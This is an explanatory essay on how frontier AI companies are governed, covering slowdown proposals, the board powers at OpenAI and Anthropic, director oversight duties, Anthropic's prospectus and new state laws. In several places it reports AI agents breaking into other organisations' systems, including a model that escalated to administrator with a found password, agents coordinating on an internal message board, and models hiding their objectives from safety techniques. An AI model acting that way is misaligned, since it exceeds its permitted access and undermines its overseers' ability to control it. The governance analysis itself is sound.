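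Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's to check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei warned that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals in which rivals hold back their products.

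The other chief executives supported the idea of slowing down more than any specific limit. Altman said he agreed and that pacing had been "a primary topic" at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised to give evaluators access on similar terms. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details still needed work, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, and that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

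Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own tests.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that others in the industry also wanted companies to get the engineering right and have independent evaluators question them, much as auditors do. The pauses give this position some support by showing that a company can stop, make repairs and continue without an agreement. But the position assumes that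 each company will stop when it should, even one that is behind and short of money.

The two governments that matter most were hostile at first. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Later in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel can provide some assurance, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

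### Assurance or enforcement?

On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, the two companies published proposals that closely match the two games. OpenAI wants developers to agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may surpass people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports OpenAI's argument that a laboratory that slows down alone can't tell whether others are doing the same, which is the problem in an assurance game. Amodei wants a law. His concern that a single company could endanger everyone by ignoring the rules, even if most developers followed them, is a reason for enforcement.

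OpenAI's proposal depends on a common measure of capability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company suggested perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower figure is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each agreed threshold.

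Amodei welcomed the measure, but it has serious weaknesses as a basis for trust. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, had admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Its essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies stayed within it, or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

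Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block the training or release of models whose risks they considered unacceptable. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days and will exempt safety and security work. The difference roughly indicates how much more delay the company would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

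Nobody can tell from the companies' statements whether they would slow down alongside others or race ahead once others had slowed, since either kind of developer has reason to call for a joint slowdown. Their willingness to be inspected is better evidence. Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October with access similar to an employee's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. A company that meant to cheat would be reluctant to allow that. However, thezvi thinks that the access at both companies falls short of what they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The evaluators can also provide only assurance, because they have no power to stop anything.

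A law with real penalties would work in either game, whereas assurance works in only one. That favours Amodei's approach if legislators can pass such a law in time. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress improves the chances, but Trump could still veto the bill.

### Who would gain from a slowdown?

Critics disagree about what is wrong with Amodei's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was in the lead when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The model with two equal developers leaves out this difference in position. A leader can gain from a general slowdown that preserves its lead, while a company in fifth place may see the slowdown as a way to keep it in fifth. Anthropic's own delay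 partly answers the objection, because the company lost time while its rivals remained free to continue. The objection is stronger when a leading company proposes the measure regulators would use to judge everyone else.

Other critics say slowing down isn't enough. The Texas congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. thezvi replies that this is an argument against an American pause that China doesn't join, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

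The best argument against a long unilateral pause is that it could hand the lead to a less careful rival, and this applies within the United States as well. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He says a company that isn't leading can also have this influence, though less of it, and admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. His argument therefore supports staying close to the front more clearly than pushing it forward.

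How long the United States can safely delay is also in dispute. Amodei accepts that American companies have enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, and thezvi thinks the advantage is larger. Both support tighter controls on advanced chips, which would extend that advantage. Amodei thinks the more ambitious global agreements are unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that rivals have checked on each other before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

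## Which powers do the boards hold today, and when would they fail?

A board that wants to slow its company down needs a legal right to do so. Public accounts of the 2026 pauses don't show whether any board used such a right, but legal documents set out the rights that OpenAI's and Anthropic's directors have. OpenAI has given a committee of directors explicit power over model releases. Anthropic's most unusual rules concern who chooses its directors.

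### OpenAI's two boards

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The terms come from two October 2025 documents: the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and the list of commitments in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

The Foundation holds a special class of shares. As long as it keeps them, only its board can appoint the company's directors. The board can also remove directors, but in the memorandum the word "sole" applies only to appointing them, so other shareholders may have some right of removal too. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell the business.

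On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance interests. A director who expects a risky model to earn $5 billion must leave that money out of her decision, although she could still argue that it would serve the mission by paying for safety research. The duty also depends on which decisions count as safety decisions, and Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it determines this.

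The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot serve as a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive everything its directors receive. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, the only other director who serves just the Foundation, attends as a non-voting observer. The Foundation's other nine directors sit on both boards. They must take annual training on their separate duties, and the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

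Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run businesses that are prominent OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, which the *OpenAI Report Card* lists as an OpenAI partner.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. He can hire experts to review the proposed change at the Foundation's expense, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute over the memorandum. But the memorandum gives him no veto, so to block a change he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

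### From a finished model to a release

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group first judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The SSC can then use its powers under the memorandum to overrule a decision to release.

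Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Many other times, it had asked for more data before its "final review", which also caused delays. He said nobody had pushed back. His testimony suggests that the committee routinely reviews models, and it is the best public evidence that a board-level body at a frontier developer has held back a release. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had disclosed which models were delayed and for how long. Managers may have accepted the requests because they respect the committee, or because the requests caused them little trouble.

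The committee can decide well only if the earlier steps give it good information. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any staff of their own. In 2023, OpenAI's directors complained of receiving inaccurate information about safety processes, and a committee that relies on management's account of a model could have the same problem.

A power to halt releases also comes too late for some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running in an internal test. The committee could probably have stopped that test if it had known about it, because its authority extends to how OpenAI develops models. But its explicit right to halt covers only the release of models and systems.

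### Anthropic's seven seats

Anthropic has a single board with seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes four of the directors. Stockholders elect the other three, and the co-founders hold a permanent majority of those votes. Public shareholders can vote too, but they can't elect anyone the founders oppose.

The founders' majority comes from one share, held by a company they set up for the purpose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which describes the revised prospectus, reports that this share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, and all the shares on sale to the public carry the other 49.9 per cent. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the special share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of them can therefore decide.

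The trust has power over Anthropic's managers only through the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To remove him, the trustees would need four directors to agree, and they could replace any director they had appointed who refused.

It is less clear who could stop a release. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company doesn't expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or "ordinary commercial strategy". Releasing a new model could easily count as either. Stokel-Walker reports that the prospectus doesn't make clear who has the final say over a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

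Anthropic's directors could still order a halt, since Delaware law puts the company's business under their direction. But they might first have to argue that the decision belongs to the board, whereas OpenAI's directors have a written right to halt a release.

### What became of the kill switch

Anthropic's trust has always allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to override the trustees, as its legal designers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They said the required majority would grow over time because the need for commitment would increase as the technology became more powerful.

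*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 forum post, described stockholders' apparent power to overrule, change or abolish the trust as a serious weakness, and objected that Anthropic had not published the details. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, considered stockholders' power over the trust a strength. They called it a "kill switch" because a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed.

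The listing moved the power to overrule the trust from investors to insiders. thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, because employees hold a special class of voting shares called Class E. The opening summary of the Anthropic prospectus describes these shares only as having votes on "certain limited matters". Outside investors could hardly overrule the trust alone, because they hold 49.9 per cent of the general vote, far below a supermajority.

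Fried and Reiter's argument therefore needs revising. They expected trustees to be careful because investors could dismiss them. Trustees now have to worry about the founders and staff. These groups may care more about the mission than ordinary investors do, but they are also closer to the executives the trust is supposed to check.

Anthropic distributes employees' votes in a way that reduces the danger of employees voting for their own profit. According to thezvi, the votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares that employees have pledged to charity. An employee who plans to keep all her shares would therefore have little say, and those with the most votes would not personally profit from the shares that gave them those votes. They might still want a high share price, because it would make their gifts larger.

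### Google, Meta and xAI

Google, Meta and xAI have no trust or nonprofit that chooses directors to protect a mission. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has an ordinary board with duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Mark Zuckerberg has extra voting rights at Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

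*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's shares with Zuckerberg's and Musk's arrangements and with the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors. The main difference from Meta is that Anthropic's founders fill only three of the seven board seats. Meta directors who opposed Zuckerberg on safety would need his votes to keep their seats.

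A founder with that much control can protect a company from impatient investors, but he can also ignore people who are right. The Straits Times article gives the example of Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise them at its annual meetings.

### What companies' safety frameworks commit them to

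Legal control of a board matters less if a company's rules never bring a dangerous model to the directors' attention. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks for handling catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared these with established practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, scoring each company on 65 weighted criteria.

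Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54 per cent.

The median score for risk governance, which includes board oversight, was 20 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from across the industry would have scored 75 per cent, a wider gap than in any other area. Most of these companies could therefore improve their governance without any scientific advance, by adopting measures that at least one competitor has already committed to. By contrast, safeguards against loss of control were underdeveloped across the industry, and many companies offered little more than research plans.

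The companies scored particularly low on having people whose job is to challenge management. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, although Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. A director trying to enforce such a framework would therefore struggle to show that anyone had broken it.

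Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down, and mostly whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. A company could therefore score well while ignoring its own rules, or score badly while a committee like OpenAI's quietly delayed models.

Some of the documents have changed since the assessment. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its unconditional promise to pause, so its leading score may reflect a stronger commitment than it has now. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the California law SB 53 and with European rules.

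Not For Private Gain calls the new document a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. It leaves out the promise to stop further development of a model that reaches a critical level of capability, and it mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to others, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally. The difference matters because OpenAI is more exposed to legal penalties for breaking the new, weaker framework than for breaking the Preparedness Framework. Under SB 53, it risks fines of up to $1 million for each violation of the new framework.

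By September 2026, OpenAI had not revised its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the framework described neither the company's two boards nor the SSC's power to halt a release. It also left the safeguards for models with critical capabilities to a later update. Before publishing that update, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had critical capabilities in cybersecurity. The company had announced in August that it would revise the framework, but until it did, directors had no published standard for judging whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

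### November 2023 again

Suppose the directors of one of these companies tried to remove the chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023, or to block the release of a finished model they considered too dangerous. The table shows who could overrule them and where the attempt would most likely fail.

| Attempt | Who could overrule it | Likeliest point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: dismiss the chief executive | No investor has a clear right to, though shareholders may be able to remove directors | Too few votes, or staff who leave |
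| OpenAI: block a release | The Foundation's full board could change the committee | The committee learns of the danger too late |
| Anthropic: dismiss the chief executive | The founders and employees, by overruling the trust | Staff side with the founders |
| Anthropic: block a release | The founders and employees in theory, though this would be drastic for one model | The decision never reaches the board |
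| Meta or xAI: either | A controlling founder | Directors give way before a vote |

In 2023, four of the board's six votes were enough to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Altman. If a simple majority still decides, six of the Foundation's 11 directors would now have to agree. Altman is one of the nine directors who sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the company. Even if Kolter and Christiano both supported his dismissal, at least four of the other eight directors would have to vote for it too. They could dismiss him through the company's board, and the Foundation could replace any company directors who opposed the decision. Dismissing an executive doesn't require the 21-day notice to California's attorney general, so the directors could still act without warning.

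The restructuring also did nothing to stop employees from following Altman to another company, and their shares are worth far more than in 2023. The directors' duty to consider only the mission might not help them much either. It would apply if they dismissed Altman over a safety matter, but a general loss of trust might not count as one. They would still have wide discretion under the law, but the 2023 board had that too, and its decision was reversed.

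One advantage of the new structure is that a board that distrusts the chief executive's account of a model can now halt that model without having to dismiss him.

**Blocking a release at OpenAI** takes far fewer votes. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI had named four members of the committee, and Christiano has since joined. If it now has five members and decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano would need only one more vote.

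Employees are also much less likely to revolt over a delay. A postponed model may lower the value of their shares for a while, but it doesn't threaten the company's existence or take away a leader they support. Microsoft would have no departing team to hire, and managers could keep working with the committee on a solution.

A majority of the Foundation's board might still try to weaken the committee, for example by replacing its members. OpenAI has to tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. Abolishing the committee's power to halt releases would break the memorandum, which neither side can end alone. But replacing its members might be lawful, and the attorney general would then have to decide whether the new committee was still doing its job.

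Four of Anthropic's seven directors could dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei, so the four chosen by the trust would have enough votes if they all agreed. Stockholders chose the other three, who include Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. If those three voted against the dismissal, it would fail unless all four of the trust's directors supported it.

Around Thanksgiving 2023, days after Altman's dismissal, investors and customers asked Anthropic's lawyer Brian Israel whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He answered that what happened at OpenAI "can't happen to us", according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. But the law professor Gillian Hadfield, who had spoken with Anthropic while it designed the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine a repeat there. The trust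 elected only one of five directors at that time, so a repeat has since become easier.

It would also be easier to reverse. At OpenAI, employees had no vote, so they had to threaten to resign. Anthropic's employees could help the founders overrule the trust without leaving their jobs, but the founders would first have to agree among themselves. If all seven kept their votes, Dario and Daniela Amodei would need two of the other five to join them before the founders' share could be used to rescue him.

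This makes the other founders a second group that can judge the dispute, which OpenAI lacked in 2023. They have worked with Amodei for years and would know far more about the dispute than most OpenAI employees did when they signed the letter supporting Altman. But those years together also make them less independent, and employees choosing between seven founders and a few outside trustees will probably trust the founders. Even if the trust won the vote, its directors would have to persuade the staff to stay.

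The trust's four directors also have the votes to block a release at Anthropic. A decision to delay would probably last, because overruling the trust to release one model would look disproportionate, especially at a company that sells itself on safety. The bigger problem is that managers decide what to bring to the board. Unless a rule requires the board to approve certain releases, the trust's directors could learn about a danger only after customers have the model.

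### Which weakness is easier to live with?

OpenAI's arrangement is better for stopping a particular model because the committee has written authority, a chair who is not a director of the company, and a record of delaying releases. Ellen Aprill, a legal scholar who has studied OpenAI's nonprofit, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offered stronger protection than earlier plans.

The objection is that nearly the same people govern the charity and the business. Aprill thinks that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreement may also change. Fried told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change it if the company's structure got in the way of a stock market listing. The attorneys general could refuse, but they have compromised before. Not For Private Gain describes the safeguards they secured in 2025 as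 notably weaker than those in OpenAI's original structure.

Fried and Reiter raise the opposite objection, that investors still can't remove OpenAI's guardians if they overreach. They think the restructuring did little to reduce the danger of another crisis like the one in 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman. Their objection is fair for the power to dismiss executives but less convincing for the power to halt a release, since an unnecessary delay costs money but leaves the company and its staff in place.

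Anthropic's guardians are more independent than OpenAI's. The trustees have no financial stake, and the trust chooses a majority of the board without putting its own members on it, whereas OpenAI's Foundation does put its members on the company's board. The founders' control also protects Anthropic from investors who might want to abandon the mission. The founders have a reason to be patient because they have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times.

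Even so, the founders have a strong financial interest in the company. The seven together hold about 1.7 billion shares, some of them as options, according to figures in Financial Express. At the offer price of $83, the average founder's holding was worth roughly $20 billion before the cost of exercising any options. A founder who gave away four-fifths would keep about $4 billion. Protos observes that public shareholders can't vote the founders out, so they have to trust them to run the company well.

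The trustees' independence depends on who they are. Frazier called the design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" and noted that the founders had helped to choose the first trustees. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. Such trustees might choose sensible directors who would handle a scandal or a failing business well but might not recognise a dangerous model.

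The balance of power between the founders and the trust will change over time. The founders' special share and the employees' voting shares will eventually expire together. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left. But if AI advances as quickly as Anthropic expects, the most dangerous decisions may come while the founders can still overrule the trust.

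## What would it take for these risks to reach the board and the public?

Directors can only act on dangers they know about. OpenAI's staff noticed the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack weeks before their leaders understood it. In 2023, the company's directors relied for information about the company on a chief executive they no longer trusted. Delaware law gives directors some responsibility for keeping themselves informed, so they can't escape blame just by never asking.

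### The duty to set up a reporting system

The oversight duty is often called the Caremark duty, after a healthcare company that paid about $250 million to settle charges over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice the payments. Chancellor William Allen approved a modest settlement in 1996 and wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they receive information about the company's compliance with the law.

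The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in 2006, in Stone v. Ritter. Directors break it if they make no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore its reports. Courts treat either failure as disloyalty rather than carelessness. Most company charters excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware law doesn't allow this for disloyalty.

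Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) concerned a board with no system for monitoring food safety. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had to recall all its products in 2015 after a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers knew that tests had repeatedly found the bacteria in its factories, but the board's minutes contained no sign that directors had discussed it. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no rule requiring managers to report bad results to it. Blue Bell argued that it followed food safety regulations and that managers briefed directors on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court said this wasn't enough for a company that sold only ice cream, because food safety was "mission critical".

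In 2021 another Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over two crashes of the 737 MAX, which killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and employees had no way to get safety complaints to the board. After the first crash, in October 2018, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and treated the crash largely as a public relations problem. The second crash followed in March 2019. The judge found it plausible that the directors had failed in both ways, by having no system for hearing about safety and by ignoring the warning when it came. Boeing's insurers paid $237.5 million to settle, and the company agreed to appoint a director with safety expertise.

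Directors therefore need only a committee or a regular agenda item for the company's central risk, a rule about what managers must report, and minutes showing that they discussed the risk, and courts rarely examine how well this system worked.

Claims still rarely succeed. Allen called the theory "possibly the most difficult" in corporation law for a plaintiff to win on. Shareholders must show bad faith in detail before they can question witnesses or demand emails. They usually rely on minutes and board papers, and since March 2025 Delaware has mostly limited their inspection rights to such formal records.

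A lawsuit against directors of the software company SolarWinds shows how poorly a board can oversee a critical risk without being held liable. Hackers had used the company's software to break into its customers' systems. Shareholders alleged that the committee responsible for cybersecurity had not reported to the full board for 26 months before the attack came to light. A judge dismissed the case in 2022. He accepted that cybersecurity was critical to the business, but concluded that poor reporting wasn't bad faith and that the directors had not allowed the company to break the law.

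### Would the duty cover AI safety?

A court would very probably treat the safety of AI models as mission critical at OpenAI or Anthropic, because models are nearly all they sell. The duty of oversight applies to a public benefit corporation (PBC) as it does to any other corporation. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's held that executives owe a version of it too, so those who fail to report a serious warning to the board may also be liable.

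It would be hard to sue the directors of OpenAI or Anthropic for having no oversight system. OpenAI has its Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee with two members, the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* Neither member is an AI researcher, but the law doesn't require that.

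Shareholders would have to show instead that the directors ignored a warning. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI's directors had heard about the agents' message board before July 2026, so they can hardly have ignored it. But directors at both companies now know that their models have broken into other organisations' systems. If a board learned of a new escape and left matters to management, it would look much more like Boeing's board.

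Shareholders face two other obstacles. First, the SolarWinds ruling suggests that they usually need to show that the company broke a law, as well as that its directors neglected a risk, and until recently few laws applied specifically to AI safety. The new state laws could strengthen the oversight duty, because shareholders could cite a developer's violation of them. Second, shareholders sue on the company's behalf, for the company's losses. Blue Bell and Boeing lost a great deal of money, but if a model harmed strangers and its developer was not fined or sued, the company would have little to recover from its directors.

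Being a public benefit corporation does not fill this gap. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who balances profit and public benefit badly has not breached the duty of loyalty. Shareholders therefore have a stronger claim against directors who never heard about a danger than against directors who heard about it and chose profit.

### What Anthropic told its investors

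US securities law also brings risks to the public, because a company that wants to sell shares must describe the main things that could go wrong. A majority of its directors must sign the registration statement containing that description, and investors can sue those who signed if the statement is misleading. Anthropic's prospectus is therefore also evidence that its directors knew about the risks it describes.

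Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as in Meta's.

**Loss of control.** Anthropic told investors that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well they are aligned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also disclosed the four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. In one, Mills reports,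 the model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight.

**AI that improves AI.** Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including its safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors. Anthropic warned that such inherited flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. AI might also advance too quickly for the company to evaluate new models. The filing therefore describes both the capability-control gap and the problem of pace.

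**Departure from the mission.** Anthropic acknowledged that it needs the best models to succeed, and that this could conflict with its safety practices. It also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide. Anthropic won a ruling in August, but Nolan reports that a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the government's supply-chain designation in September, and that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Refusing the Pentagon's terms may still do the company considerable harm.

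**Its own governance.** *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) notes that investors also learned they may find it hard to replace directors and managers. Because the trust controls most board seats, Anthropic doesn't have to follow Nasdaq's rule that only independent directors choose board candidates. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the nominating and governance committee. She therefore helps shape the board that oversees her and her brother.

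### Candour or legal protection?

Mills calls the filing "unusually candid", and there is a good case for that. No law obliged Anthropic to tell investors so explicitly that its ability to measure alignment might get worse, and a company that wanted only to sell shares would have avoided the word "existential". The filing also gives specific, embarrassing details of the break-ins.

Risk factors can also be read as legal protection. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. An investor who loses money will find it harder to sue over a danger the company described in advance. Lawyers also have a reason to insist that companies disclose real incidents. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent because it had warned that privacy failures might happen without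 saying that it had already found one.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) thinks the filing says little about the risks to people other than investors, and wants a second kind of prospectus for the public. The blogger thezvi finds that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and that Anthropic treats alignment mostly as a routine problem. The warnings quoted above give no probabilities, although Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent.

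The complaint about the audience is the most serious. A prospectus is written for shareholders, who can lose only the value of their shares, so its writers have no reason to dwell on damage beyond that. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $4 trillion of damage. Its shareholders could lose at most $1.5 trillion, and the other $2.5 trillion would fall on people who own no shares.

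Both readings are probably right about different things. Anthropic was frank that the dangers exist, and it had legal reasons to be. But the warnings give outsiders almost no way to tell whether a danger is growing. Readers learn that reviewers might fall behind the agents' work, but not what share of that work the reviewers check now or checked last year. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the problem is "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences". Such an issue is hard to govern without those figures. The filing also leaves the board a lot of discretion, which ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes as "wiggle room" in the company's promise to put humanity's benefit first.

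### What recent rules add

State laws now require some of the reporting that company law leaves to directors.

- **California.** SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must share the concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter.
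- **New York.** The RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a state office to oversee them.
- **Illinois.** Since 1 January 2025, the state's whistleblower law has protected employees who warn a supervisor or board member about a serious danger to public safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Illinois has also legislated for outside audits of large AI developers.
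- **The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to adopt internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The quarterly reports required by California law matter most for boards, because they bring warnings to directors without relying on the chief executive to pass them on. Directors who receive one can't later say they didn't know. But the law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical risks, which may not include an engineer who happens to find a problem. It also defines critical incidents narrowly, and most of the categories involve death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face may well not have qualified.

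The accord's promise of an outside auditor could add more than its promise of a board committee, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have such committees. How much it adds depends largely on who hires the auditor. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Enron paid Arthur Andersen millions and that Andersen approved its accounts.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an incentive for developers to accept outside checks. Governments would license several private bodies to certify developers, and a developer that met the higher standard would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models. Ball would regulate the whole company rather than individual models, so the certifier could examine models used only internally, which would have included the agents at OpenAI. However, developers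 could shop for the most lenient certifier, a risk that Ball recognises and tries to prevent with government supervision. Victims of misuse would also lose a defendant who can pay.

### When software decides what the board should see

All of these rules depend on somebody recognising a warning and passing it on. Companies increasingly use AI models to read and summarise internal documents. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tests whether an ordinary business instruction changes a model's assessment of what directors should see.

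Eight models played the financial operations assistant of a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each read one document containing an ambiguous warning: rising workplace accidents, near misses concentrated on one shift, or a chemical on the border between two hazard categories. A company expert offered a reassuring explanation in every document. The model then rated the problem's severity and decided whether it needed the board's attention.

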